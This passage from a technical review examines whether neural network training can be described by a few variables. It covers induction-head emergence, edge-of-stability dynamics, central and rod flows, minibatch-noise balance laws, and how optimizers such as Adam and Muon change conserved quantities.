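Suppose the starting eigenvalues take K + 1 different values, none equal to c, in adjustable proportions. The proportions add up to 1, so K of them are free. The curves for different starting values are linearly independent, so the path of m₁ alone determines all the proportions. A model with r variables would therefore need a different starting state for every set of proportions, because equal starting states produce equal paths. But no continuous map from a K-dimensional region to r dimensions is one-to-one if K is larger than r, and K can be as large as we like.

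The map must be continuous because a discontinuous one could encode many numbers in one, for example by interleaving their digits. The result also concerns the limit of infinite d. A single d × d matrix has only d eigenvalues, so its first d moments determine the rest and the model is finite, though not small when d = 400.

Such chains also arise outside attention. *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders* (2026) derives one for linear networks that learn to reproduce their inputs.

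### Cutting the chain short

Xu and colleagues also prove that a finite model can be a good approximation. They keep all moments that involve products of up to n matrices and set the rest to zero. The error in any fixed low-order moment then falls exponentially as n increases.

They tested this with a softmax model on sequences of two tokens, with dimension 400, batches of 512 fresh examples and a learning rate of 0.01. Keeping more moments brought the predicted curves closer to the simulated training run. They show this comparison in a plot but don't report a numerical value for the error.

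The theorem requires strong weight decay, a penalty that continually shrinks the weights. The simulation used no weight decay, so the theorem does not explain why the simulation succeeded. In the solvable example, weight decay strong enough for the proof would shrink all the student's eigenvalues to zero, so the student would learn nothing.

Without weight decay, adding moments does not always improve the prediction. Xu and colleagues show that, in the solvable example, the truncated equations reproduce the Taylor expansion of the exact solution around time 0. For start B, that expansion converges only up to time 0.27, before training has finished. Beyond that time, adding moments eventually makes the prediction worse.

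### Fast and slow phases

The way a network builds S also affects whether it learns. Xu and colleagues start the student with no information about the teacher, apart from the multiple of the identity that every matrix of the form WWᵀ contains. For some losses, training S directly leaves it uninformed for at least on the order of d² log d examples. With tied attention, the identity component makes the student's overlap with the teacher grow from the start, at an initial rate proportional to the student's average eigenvalue and to the variance of the teacher's eigenvalues. Under mild conditions, the overlap becomes substantial within about d² log d examples. In simulations with d = 400 and quadratic or cubic activations, tied attention learned while direct training remained stuck.

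Untied attention, S = UVᵀ, has no guaranteed identity component. Instead, training has two phases, because the average score

m = Tr(UVᵀ)/√d

changes about d times faster than the moments.

In the fast phase, the moments are practically frozen. The average score m slides to a minimum of the loss for those fixed moments:

dm/dt = −(a + b) ∂L/∂m,

where a = Tr(UUᵀ)/d and b = Tr(VVᵀ)/d. In the slow phase, the moments follow another endless chain, and m keeps adjusting to remain at the minimum. The mean can then be computed from the moments, which removes one variable but leaves infinitely many.

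The student learns nothing about the teacher's matrix during the fast phase, but that phase can determine whether the student learns about it during the slow phase. For one token and squared error, the first push towards the teacher is proportional to the product of the average slopes of the student's and teacher's activation functions. The student's average slope may be zero at first because positive and negative slopes cancel. If the fast phase shifts m, they may no longer cancel, and learning can begin. The fast phase cannot change the teacher's average slope. If that is zero, the student learns nothing about the matrix for more than d² log d examples. The separation into phases also requires technical conditions, including strong weight decay and a loss that is locally bowl-shaped in m.

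### Induction heads in real language models

These models omit most of what a language model contains. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* studied real pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, and found that induction heads appeared abruptly between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. At the same time, in-context learning improved and the loss briefly fell faster.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for a general rule. They measured how strongly heads attend to the correct earlier token in repeated random sequences, and recorded when this score began to rise. For batches of B sequences, each C tokens long, the number of updates before the rise was approximately

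574,000 / (B^0.37 C^0.62).

The predicted and observed numbers of training tokens had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size had no significant effect. This agrees with the 19-coordinate theorem, in which the number of coordinates does not depend on the network's dimension, but it could also fit many other theories.

Doubling the number of pairs in the context quadruples the training time in the toy task, but doubling the context length in pretraining reduces the number of updates by about 35%. Aoyama and colleagues explain that a longer context makes the right token harder to find but also supplies more tokens per update and more repeated word pairs. The toy model includes only the first of these effects. It also cannot explain why larger batches make the rise happen earlier, because it uses the exact average gradient.

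The statistics of the text can prevent an induction head from forming. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small models on artificial text, controlling how often tokens recurred and how often a recurring token was followed by the same token as before. When 10% of tokens were recurrences, induction heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time, but not if it followed 10% or 20% of the time. In the toy task this rate is 100%, because the final item always has the same label as before.

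Some evidence suggests that slow growth can be hidden behind a sudden change. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced induction heads back to the training examples that influenced them most, and found these spread evenly over training. It also masked 95% of the examples in a 100-step window around the transition, and the heads still developed. These results are consistent with β and α growing long before the loss changes, but other equations could also explain them.

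Real models also have many heads that could take on each role. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) examined 22 saved versions of each of two Pythia language models, with 160 and 410 million parameters. Before the head that attends to the previous token had formed, the singular values and related properties of the weights did not reliably reveal which head it would be. The toy transformer has only one head per layer, so its equations cannot describe which of several heads takes on a role.

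The circuit also keeps changing after it forms. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Yongzhong Xu (2026) followed three models with about a billion active parameters each. Most of the final induction heads were already recognizable within the first 0.3% to 2% of training, but some strong early heads later faded and new ones appeared. Of all the heads in either the early or the final circuit, only about a third were in both. The earliest available version of one model had already been trained on 20 billion tokens, so its first induction heads may have formed and changed before they could be observed.

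Induction heads also account for only part of in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found them in seven Pythia models after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps. Another type of head, which represents the task that a set of examples demonstrates, appeared at around step 16,000 and kept strengthening until the end of training.

An abrupt change during pretraining may come from the growing amount of data rather than from a plateau in the training dynamics. Pretraining mostly uses new text at each step, so training time and the amount of data grow together. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, separated the two by training small BERT models on fixed data sets of different sizes and selecting the version of each model with the lowest validation loss. Heads that track grammatical relations emerged sharply as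 the data sets grew. In a solvable model with one vector per head, Catteau and colleagues found that the best fit itself changes abruptly at a critical number of examples. Their derivation uses a non-rigorous method from statistical physics, but simulations support the result.

None of these pretraining studies tests whether three, 19 or any other number of equations describes the weights. They track attention patterns, weight statistics or performance at selected moments, but networks with very different weight trajectories could produce the same curves. A direct test would be to fit a reduced model to one pretraining run and use it to predict another with a different context length or starting scale.

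## What finite steps, gradient noise and other optimizers change

No real training run follows gradient flow exactly. Training takes finite steps, usually estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, and often uses an optimizer such as Adam or Muon instead of plain gradient descent. Each of these differences changes the quantities that gradient flow conserves, and therefore changes the reduced equations that depend on those quantities.

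### Step size and curvature

For a single weight x with loss ½cx², where c is the curvature, one gradient step of size η multiplies x by 1 − ηc. Gradient flow for time η multiplies it by e^(−ηc).

| ηc | x after ten steps, starting from 1 | x under gradient flow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.349 | 0.368 |
| 1.5 | 0.001 | 0.0000003 |
| 2.1 | 2.59 | 0.0000000008 |

In the first row, the flow is a good approximation. In the second, x changes sign at every step but still converges. In the third, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, so gradient descent diverges, even though the flow converges faster than in the first two rows.

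With many weights, the same rule applies along each direction of curvature. The largest curvature of the loss at the current weights, called the sharpness, therefore determines whether a step size η is stable. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent diverges if the sharpness exceeds 2/η.

### The product network with a step of 0.4

In the product network aw with target 2, the curvature depends on the weights, so training can change its own stability. Write e for the error 2 − aw. One step turns a into a + ηew and w into w + ηea. Squaring and subtracting gives

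new (a² − w²) = (1 − η²e²) × old (a² − w²).

Gradient flow conserves λ = a² − w², but a finite step shrinks it whenever the error is nonzero and η|e| is below √2. Starting from (2, ½) with η = 0.4, the first few steps are:

| Step | a | w | Output | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 2.20 | 1.30 | 2.86 | 3.15 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 2.78 |
| 3 | 1.98 | 1.28 | 2.53 | 2.29 |
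| 4 | 1.71 | 0.86 | 1.47 | 2.19 |
| End | 1.80 | 1.11 | 2.00 | 1.99 |

At any solution with output 2, the sharpness is a² + w² = √(λ² + 16). Gradient flow keeps λ at 3.75 and ends where the sharpness is 5.48. With a step of 0.4, the stability limit is 5, so gradient descent cannot settle there because each step near that point would multiply the error by −1.19. The output oscillates around 2, and the oscillations reduce λ until the sharpness is low enough for the error to shrink to zero. The run ends at a flatter solution than gradient flow predicts, with a sharpness of 4.47.

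The effect depends strongly on the step size. With η = 0.01, the same run loses only about 0.1% of λ. If λ starts at zero, it stays zero at any step size, so the balanced equations for linear networks keep their symmetry under finite steps, although their timing changes and they can still become unstable.

### The edge of stability in ordinary networks

The example matters for real training because choosing steps well below the limit is rarely practical, as Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. They trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, which computes the gradient from all the training data, and measured the sharpness during training. As long as the sharpness was below 2/η, it tended to keep rising, which they call progressive sharpening.

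One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 tanh units and learned to classify 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. With a step of 0.01, the sharpness climbed to the limit of 200. The weights then began to oscillate along the direction of greatest curvature, at first too weakly to affect the loss. After about 215 steps the oscillations were large enough to make the loss spike. Training did not diverge but entered a regime called the edge of stability. The sharpness stayed at or just above the limit for the rest of the run, and the loss fell over the long term while fluctuating from step to step.

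To show that the step size was limiting the sharpness, Cohen and colleagues cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run. The sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped rising only near the new limit.

A small enough step avoids these effects, but it can be too small to be practical. When a standard convolutional network was trained on CIFAR-10 with gradient flow, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying below the stability limit throughout would require a step under 0.0009. Sharpness rises less in wider or shallower networks and on easier tasks, the settings in which reduced models are often derived.

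The product network shows only part of this behaviour, because its final sharpness is well below the stability limit of 2/η. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, note that this is true of many simple problems, while the sharpness of real networks ends just below the limit. They constructed a simple function whose final sharpness is close to the limit and rigorously analysed its training in a large region.

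### Two equations for the oscillation

An even simpler model shows why the sharpness hovers instead of running away. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, studies a loss with two weights,

½(y + ζx)x² − ε(x + y),

where ε is small and ζ is a constant. The first term forms a valley along x = 0, whose curvature at position y is simply y. The second term pushes y slowly upwards, so the valley gets steeper until y reaches 2/η.

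At that point x starts to change sign at every step. Let √ε·a be the size of this oscillation and √ε·s the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. With time measured in units of 1/√ε steps, they approximately obey

da/dt = ηas and ds/dt = η(1 − ½a²).

While the sharpness is above the limit, the oscillation grows. Once a² exceeds 2, the oscillation pushes the sharpness down faster than the slope of the valley pushes it up. The sharpness then drops below the limit, the oscillation shrinks, and the cycle starts again. Damian and colleagues derived this mechanism, called self-stabilization, in earlier work.

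The two equations conserve ½s² + ¼a² − ½ln a², so the cycle repeats exactly. But Berthier shows that this quantity changes more slowly, over about 1/ε steps. In this model, the cycles die down if ζ² is above 2/9 and grow otherwise. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, they died down while one curvature was at the limit, then became larger and persisted when a second curvature reached it. Berthier explains that oscillations with two unstable directions generally have no steady state.

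A reduced model that works under gradient flow therefore needs extra variables at the edge of stability. Even with one unstable direction, it must also track the sharpness and the size of the oscillation. With k unstable directions, the number of interacting quantities grows like k², and their motion is often chaotic.

### Averaging out the oscillation

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoid this complexity by modelling only the average path. Suppose the weights oscillate around a point θ by a displacement x along the sharpest direction u. The gradient at the displaced point is

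∇L(θ) + xSu + ½x²∇S + smaller terms,

where S is the sharpness at θ. Averaged over the oscillation, the middle term vanishes because x is positive as often as negative. The term with x² does not. It acts as a penalty on sharpness, and the average path follows

dθ/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S),

where σ² is the average of x² and one unit of time is one step. It remains to find σ². Since the sharpness stays near 2/η at the edge of stability, Cohen and colleagues choose the one value that holds it exactly there:

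σ² = −2 ∇S·∇L / ‖∇S‖².

This is the central flow for one unstable direction. When the sharpness is below 2/η, σ² is zero and the equation is ordinary gradient flow. For several unstable directions, a covariance matrix replaces σ². In every case, the flow follows the steepest descent that keeps the sharpness from exceeding 2/η. In Berthier's example, it keeps y at 2/η and predicts an average a² of 2, the value at which the two forces on the sharpness cancel.

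The derivation is heuristic, so the main support comes from experiments. Cohen and colleagues compared the central flow with full-batch training on a convolutional network, a ResNet, a vision transformer, an LSTM, a sequence transformer and the sequence model Mamba. In weight space, gradient descent generally stayed close to the central flow but moved far from gradient flow. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the variance of the oscillations in each unstable direction.

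The central flow matches training less closely as the step size increases. At very large steps, gradient descent sometimes diverges in the middle of training, which the central flow never does. ReLU activations, max-pooling and large spikes in the gradient also make the flow less accurate, and it tends to be less accurate for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, than for squared error. Computing the flow takes a lot of computation, so all these tests used small networks and data sets.

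Berthier gives a formal derivation as ε → 0, where the oscillation, the self-stabilization cycle and the drift along the valley happen on widely separated timescales. The derivation also shows that without the term −εx in the loss, x becomes exponentially small before y reaches the limit. There is then almost nothing to amplify, so y continues far past the limit before the oscillation becomes noticeable. In Berthier's simulation, the delayed correction was so strong that training diverged.

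Several newer models keep the self-stabilization cycle and average only over pairs of consecutive steps. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Rod Flow*, track the midpoint of two consecutive weight settings and the squared half-distance between them. On a quadratic loss with ηc = 2.1, their equation makes the squared half-distance grow by a factor of 1.23 per step, compared with the correct 1.21. But *Edge Flow* (2026), which follows the direction and size of the oscillation explicitly, reports a test in which the sharpness under the rod flow drifted far above the limit, as it does under gradient flow.

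In *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, Regis and Chewi (2026) correct an error in their original rod flow equations and show that averaging the corrected flow over the self-stabilization cycle gives the central flow. Berthier's comparison suggests that the choice between these models has little effect on accuracy. The newer models produce the cycles, but often with the wrong size or timing, so they are only slightly more accurate than the central flow.

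### Minibatch noise and the law of balance

In the product network, training on small random batches has a simple effect on λ. Let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output aw, averaged over a batch. The calculation from the full-batch case still works, with g in place of the error:

new λ = (1 − η²g²) × old λ.

In full-batch training, g goes to zero as the network fits the data, so λ stops changing. With batches of size B, g keeps fluctuating if the network cannot fit every example exactly. Its average is zero at the best fit, but the average of g² is C/B, where C is the variance of the derivative across examples. λ therefore keeps shrinking long after the loss has stopped improving.

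Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, call the continuous-time version the law of balance:

d|λ|/dt = −(η/B)·C·|λ|.

The derivation starts from a stochastic differential equation in which random noise continuously perturbs the weights. The noise cancels out of the equation for λ, so λ decays smoothly even though both weights fluctuate.

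They checked this on a product network with loss (awx − y)², where the input x is Gaussian and the target y is x plus random noise. λ stayed constant without gradient noise and decayed to zero with stochastic gradient descent. When they added independent Gaussian noise to the weights instead, λ drifted without limit. The decay therefore depends on the structure of minibatch noise, which always pushes the two weights in related directions.

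λ shrinks much more slowly with larger batches. If the input and the target noise both have variance 1, C is 4 at the best fit. With a step size of 0.01, λ then halves about every 1,700 steps with one example per batch, and about every 170,000 steps with 100 examples per batch.

This matters for any reduced model that fixes λ at its starting value. Under gradient flow, the product network that starts at (10, 0.1) is lazy, and its mobility stays at about 100. If its targets are noisy and it trains for long enough in small batches, λ decays and the mobility falls towards 4. The frozen-kernel model would then predict the initial drop in the loss accurately but overestimate how fast the network later adapts to a change in the target by a factor of about 25.

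In larger networks, zero is not always the resting value. Suppose a loss does not change when one group of weights U is multiplied by a number and another group V is divided by it. The law then becomes

d(‖U‖² − ‖V‖²)/dt = (η/B)(N_U − N_V),

where N_U and N_V are the total variances of the single-example gradients for the two groups. Training stops changing the difference when the two variances are equal, which may require one group to be larger than the other. Ziyin and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 20 inputs, 200 hidden units and 20 outputs. The sizes of its two layers became only roughly equal, but the noise terms balanced closely.

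Ziyin, Li and colleagues prove in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) that, for a broad class of symmetries, the weight settings connected by a symmetry include exactly one resting point, which may lie at infinity. For example, normalization layers can make the loss independent of the overall size of some weights. Noise then makes those weights grow throughout training unless something else shrinks them.

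In a matrix factorization experiment, stochastic gradient descent reached solutions that agreed with the predicted resting point, while full-batch descent from the same start ended about an order of magnitude away. Noisy training gradually removes the initial imbalance that gradient flow preserves, so a reduced model of noisy training needs to keep track of fewer starting values.

The drift stops if the network fits every training example exactly, because the gradient noise then disappears. Ziyin and colleagues argue that this exception does not matter for large language models, which are trained on far more text than they could fit exactly.

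### Weight decay

Suppose weight decay adds γ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. For the product network under gradient flow, this gives

dλ/dt = −4γλ,

so λ shrinks exponentially even without noise. With both effects present, the rates add: |λ| decays at rate 4γ + ηC/B.

A reduced model can handle weight decay easily, because λ is now a known function of time. With the loss ½(z − 2)² + γ(a² + w²), the output z obeys

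dz/dt = (2 − z)√(λ² + 4z²) − 4γz, with λ = λ₀e^(−4γt).

This is still one equation. Starting from (2, ½) with γ = 0.01, the output gets close to its target within about one unit of time, but λ halves only every 17 units. The mobility therefore keeps falling, from about 5.5 to just under 4, long after the loss has levelled off. The penalty makes the output settle at 1.98.

The other quadratic conserved quantities that come from rescaling symmetries decay exponentially in the same way. Weight decay thus moves a linear network towards balance, where its modes follow the simplest equations, but it also changes the final values of those modes.

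### Momentum and Adam

Momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to the next one, changes the stability limit as well as the speed of training. Cohen and colleagues showed in 2021 that the limit on the sharpness is (2 + 2β)/η for standard (Polyak) momentum and (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η) for Nesterov momentum, which evaluates the gradient slightly ahead of the current weights. With η = 0.01 and β = 0.9, these limits are 380 and 136, compared with 200 for plain gradient descent. In their experiments, the sharpness rose to the limit for the type of momentum used and levelled off.

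Momentum also breaks the conservation of λ, even in continuous time. With a memory lasting μ units of time, the weights obey μ d²θ/dt² + dθ/dt = −∇L. For the product network this implies

μ d²λ/dt² + dλ/dt = 2μ[(da/dt)² − (dw/dt)²].

The smaller weight moves faster because its gradient is proportional to the larger weight. The right-hand side is therefore negative when λ is positive, so λ shrinks. If the memory is short, λ shrinks at a rate of about 2μe²λ, where e is the error. A finite step also shrinks λ, at a rate of ηe²λ, so a memory of μ has about the same effect on λ as a step size of 2μ. At fixed β, both effects disappear as the step size goes to zero.

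Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. In its simplest limit, with no running averages, every weight moves at the same speed and only the sign of its gradient matters. In the product network with positive weights and an output below the target, a and w therefore grow at the same rate, which conserves a − w instead of λ = a² − w². From (2, ½), a − w stays at 1.5 and the weights end at (2.35, 0.85), while λ rises from 3.75 to 4.80. A model that held λ constant would give the wrong final weights and sharpness, even though the true dynamics are still one-dimensional.

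Ordinary Adam lies between this limit and gradient descent, and its running averages are additional variables. For RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derived a central flow that tracks the running average ν of each squared gradient alongside the weights. At the edge of stability, ν usually approached a value that depends only on the current weights. Replacing ν with that value gives an equation in the weights alone, but this equation follows training less accurately than the full central flow.

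The original central flows did not include momentum. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* adds versions for momentum, Adam and AdamW (Adam with weight decay). In an example with AdamW, both the rod flow and the central flow followed the training of a fully connected network more closely than an equation that ignores the oscillations. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) includes momentum in the rod flow by tracking it alongside the weights, which roughly doubles the number of variables.

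### Muon changes the order of learning

Muon treats the gradient of each weight matrix as a whole and sets all the nonzero singular values of the update to approximately 1, so every direction in the matrix receives an equally large step. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, analyse a simplified version without momentum.

In a two-layer linear network with aligned, balanced weights, simplified Muon makes the two layers' strengths for each mode grow at speed 1, however strong the mode is. From a tiny start, the mode's total strength grows as t² until it reaches its singular value s, at time √s. With singular values of 3 and 1, the weaker mode finishes at time 1 and the stronger at time 1.73. Gradient descent learns them in the opposite order, nearly finishing the stronger mode before the weaker one becomes visible. Dragutinović and colleagues credit this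 result to Vasudeva and colleagues and extend the comparison to linear attention, where gradient descent learns heads one at a time and simplified Muon learns them all together.

The plateaus also disappear, because both layers grow at full speed no matter how weak the mode is. Starting at strength 0.001 instead of zero saves only 0.03 units of time.

If a mode's two layers start with different strengths c and d, simplified Muon keeps c − d constant while the mode grows, so c² − d² changes. Layers that start with equal strengths stay equal, but for any other start the constants in the gradient-flow equations are wrong.

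Dragutinović and colleagues tested whether this difference in order affects what nonlinear networks learn. They added a bright pixel to images of handwritten digits, whose position indicated the correct label. A convolutional network trained with stochastic gradient descent relied mainly on the shape of the digit for much longer than one trained with full Muon. But when the pixel was bright enough, gradient descent learned to use the pixel first, and Muon did better on images without it. So the order in which an optimizer learns features can help or hurt, depending on which feature is stronger.

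In another task, a linear network had to connect seven kinds of input to seven kinds of output through a shared hidden layer. Training covered only two outputs for each input. With gradient descent, the network learned a shared representation and solved the combinations left out of training. With simplified Muon, it fitted the training combinations equally well but failed on most of the others, and its hidden layer had a higher effective rank. Both runs used the same architecture and data, so a model of training that leaves out the optimizer could not predict this difference.

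### How far the repairs reach

The oldest way to correct for finite steps is a modified equation, which adds a term to gradient flow so that its solution passes closer to the actual steps. The first correction, which Barrett and Dherin applied to neural networks in 2021, amounts to replacing the loss L with

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖².

For one weight with ηc = 0.1, this changes the prediction after ten steps from 0.368 to 0.350, compared with the true value of 0.349. In the product network, it makes λ decay at rate ηe²λ, which is the leading term of the true drift. Starting from (2, ½) with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent ends with λ at 3.70, while the modified equation predicts 3.72.

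The correction cannot describe oscillations, however. When ηc is above 1, x changes sign at every step, and no smooth first-order equation for x alone passes through those points. At ηc = 2.1, gradient descent diverges, but the correction makes the predicted convergence faster. Cohen and colleagues (2024) found that on neural networks the correction was slightly more accurate than gradient flow before training reached the edge of stability and failed once it did.

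The product network with a step of 0.4 is a hard test for every smooth description:

| | Final λ | Final weights | Final sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 3.75 | 2.15, 0.93 | 5.48 |
| Modified equation | 3.66 | 2.13, 0.94 | 5.42 |
| Central flow | 3.00 | 2.00, 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Gradient descent | 1.99 | 1.80, 1.11 | 4.47 |

The central flow is the only one of the three that ends at a solution within the stability limit, but it covers less than half the distance to the true λ. It assumes that oscillations build up gradually once the sharpness reaches the limit. Here the first step moves the output from 1 to 2.86, so there is no slow drift to separate from the oscillation.

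The exact rule for λ contains g², whose average is the square of the mean derivative plus the noise term C/B. The standard stochastic differential equation keeps the noise term but ignores the squared mean, while the modified equation does the opposite. With a full batch there is no noise, so the stochastic equation reduces to gradient flow and does not capture the edge of stability. It is most useful for small steps and long runs, where the mean derivative is close to zero but the noise has time to accumulate. In the overlap equations for high-dimensional data, the effect of the noise can be averaged exactly because each step is small compared with the input dimension.

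For other optimizers, the right stochastic equation may be unknown. *Muon Dynamics as a Spectral Wasserstein Flow* (2026) gives continuous-time equations for Muon with momentum, but warns that standard arguments about gradient noise do not apply to Muon. The update depends nonlinearly on the gradient, so applying Muon to the average gradient over batches is different from applying it to each batch's gradient and then averaging.

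None of these corrections reduces the number of variables by itself. A central flow for a million weights still has a million equations, and it requires the sharpness and its gradient at every moment. A small model must also express the sharpness in its reduced variables, as λ and z allow in the product network. There is also no central flow yet for minibatch training. Cohen and colleagues consider it unclear whether stochastic gradient descent oscillates around any deterministic path, though they suggest that an equation might still predict the loss curve or the network's outputs.

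## Whether measured training runs of ordinary networks are low-dimensional

The reduced models discussed so far start from equations. Researchers can also start from a recorded training run and look for a few variables that describe it. This works for networks whose training equations nobody can solve, but variables that describe a finished run well might not have been enough to predict it.

### Principal components and random walks

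The simplest method is to save the weights many times during training and treat each saved copy as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which these points vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary next most, and so on. If the first few directions account for most of the variance, the training path lies close to a low-dimensional plane.

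Random walks pass this test too. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that when a long walk has far more dimensions than steps, its k-th component holds a share of

6/(π²k²)

of the variance. The first component alone holds 61%, and the first twelve hold 95%.

This happens because independent random steps in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. The inner product of two positions then depends only on how many steps they share, which is the same for every walk. Over a walk of n steps, the coordinate along the k-th principal component follows the curve cos(πkt/n), where t is the step number. A plot of the second component against the first is therefore a smooth parabola, even though every step was random.

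A random walk's position gives no information about the direction of its next step, so it has no law of motion to discover, even when a few components account for most of the variance in its path. A few dominant components are therefore not evidence of a closed system in a few variables. Such a system can also produce a path with many components, because a path that depends on a single variable can bend through many dimensions.

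Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared their formula with the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, over 150,000 steps. The variances generally matched those of a random walk, but the first component's variance was larger, so the network moved like a random walk with a steady drift.

*Representational drift in a code model* (2026) found even less directed motion in one layer of a language model for code. If each step moves a weight by η in an independent direction, D steps should move it by about η√D. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, the weights moved 65% of that distance early in training and 30% late. Successive steps partly cancelled, which confined the weights to a shrinking region.

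Other runs do differ from a random walk. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) studies networks that generalize only long after fitting their training examples. The first principal component held 68% to 83% of the variance in the path of the attention weights, 5 to 20 standard deviations above a random-walk baseline. In similar experiments, *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) used two to six components to rebuild final networks with 95% of their original accuracy, though some networks needed more than 30 to reach 99%. These components were computed from the path that led to the final network, so the result shows that the path can be compressed but doesn't show that its beginning determines its end.

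The choice of baseline matters as well. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), which optimizes compressed representations of text instead of network weights, compares each run with random walks that take the run's own step sizes in shuffled order and in random directions. Much of the low dimensionality it found with smaller models was consistent with what such walks produce.

### Directions of high curvature

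Another approach is to find the directions in which the loss curves most. These are the leading eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. In classification tasks, the number of unusually large eigenvalues is roughly the number of classes. In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) measured how much of the gradient lies in these directions.

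They trained fully connected, convolutional and residual networks on the ten-class datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. At first, the top ten directions held little of the gradient's squared length, but their share soon rose close to 1. After about 100 steps, the space spanned by these directions changed little, while the space spanned by the next ten kept changing.

To first order, a gradient-descent step with learning rate η lowers the loss by η‖g‖², where g is the gradient. If almost all of g lies in ten directions, a step restricted to those directions should lower the loss almost as much. Gur-Ari and colleagues therefore suggested that learning may happen mostly in this small subspace.

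Song, Ahn and Yun (2025) tested this suggestion in *Does SGD really happen in tiny subspaces?*. They trained networks with stochastic gradient descent until the gradient was closely aligned with the high-curvature directions. When they then restricted every update to those directions, the loss stopped falling. When they instead removed those directions from every update, the small remainder reduced the loss as effectively as ordinary training did. At the switch, a convolutional network had reached 53% training accuracy and a transformer 69%, so both still had much to learn.

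Their example with two weights shows how this can happen. The loss is ½(1000x² + y²), and each step uses one of two training examples, whose losses differ from this average by +100xy and −100xy. With a step size of 0.0001, x shrinks within tens of steps, while y takes thousands. The random choice of example keeps pushing x away from zero, typically by about 0.023y. Because the curvature along x is 1000 times the curvature along y, this small displacement makes the gradient along x about 23 times as large as the gradient along y. The gradient therefore points almost entirely along x, but the movements along x cancel out over time. Lasting progress comes from reducing y, which an update restricted to x never changes.

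The networks behaved the same way. The alignment disappeared when Song and colleagues switched to full-batch gradient descent with a small step size, and returned when they switched back. At the edge of stability, oscillations produced the alignment without random noise, and restricting updates to the high-curvature directions failed again.

Later experiments support this division. *BSFA* (2025) scaled the two parts of the update separately and found that the high-curvature part mainly affects stability, while the remainder sets the speed of training. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) found that high-curvature updates also fail when several workers train separate copies of a network and periodically combine them. But *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reports that discarding the high-curvature directions from the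 start often made training unstable at larger learning rates.

These directions fail, but other small subspaces may work. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) selects directions by how a small change in the initial weights affects the final weights. Restricting training to about 750 directions in which such changes grow, or about 1,000 in which they shrink, did little harm to the final test loss. However, finding these directions requires a completed training run.

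### Modes fitted to recorded updates

The curvature experiments show that the size of a movement is a poor guide to its effect. Honarvar (2026), in *Mode Dynamics*, measures the movement of the weights and its effect on the network's outputs separately. The method collects the changes in the weights between consecutive checkpoints and uses a singular value decomposition to write each change as

θₜ₊₁ − θₜ = a₁(t)u₁ + a₂(t)u₂ + …

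Each u is a fixed direction in weight space, called a mode, and each a(t) is its amplitude at checkpoint t. (For deep linear networks, "mode" meant a direction in the data.) A mode's approximate contribution to the change in the outputs is its amplitude times the derivative of the outputs along u. Adding these contributions over the run reconstructs what the network learned.

| Network | Modes kept | Variation in output reconstructed (R²) |
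|---|---|---|
| Sine regression, 97 to 385 weights | 10 | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-100 autoencoder, 730,000 weights | 50 | 0.912 |
| Pythia-70M language model, 70 million weights | 20 | 0.967 |

In the autoencoder, the 50 modes accounted for 44% of the squared movement of the weights, so much of the movement had little effect on the output. For the sine and Pythia networks, reconstructions were much worse when the derivatives were kept at their initial values, so a lazy approximation would not have been enough.

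The high score for Pythia is misleading because it weighs the model's scores for all 50,304 possible tokens equally, while the model's prediction depends only on the highest. The reconstruction never picked the same token as the real model in the test contexts. With twice as many updates, 80 of 100 modes and more accurate integration, the two agreed in 64% of contexts.

The number of modes also depends on how often the developers saved the model. Honarvar first used 51 Pythia checkpoints, which give 50 updates and therefore at most 50 modes, however complicated the training was. A small transformer trained with full batches on 30 sequences provides better evidence of low dimensionality. Honarvar recorded 1,000 updates in each of five runs, and only 47 to 52 singular values per run exceeded about 0.0001 of the largest.

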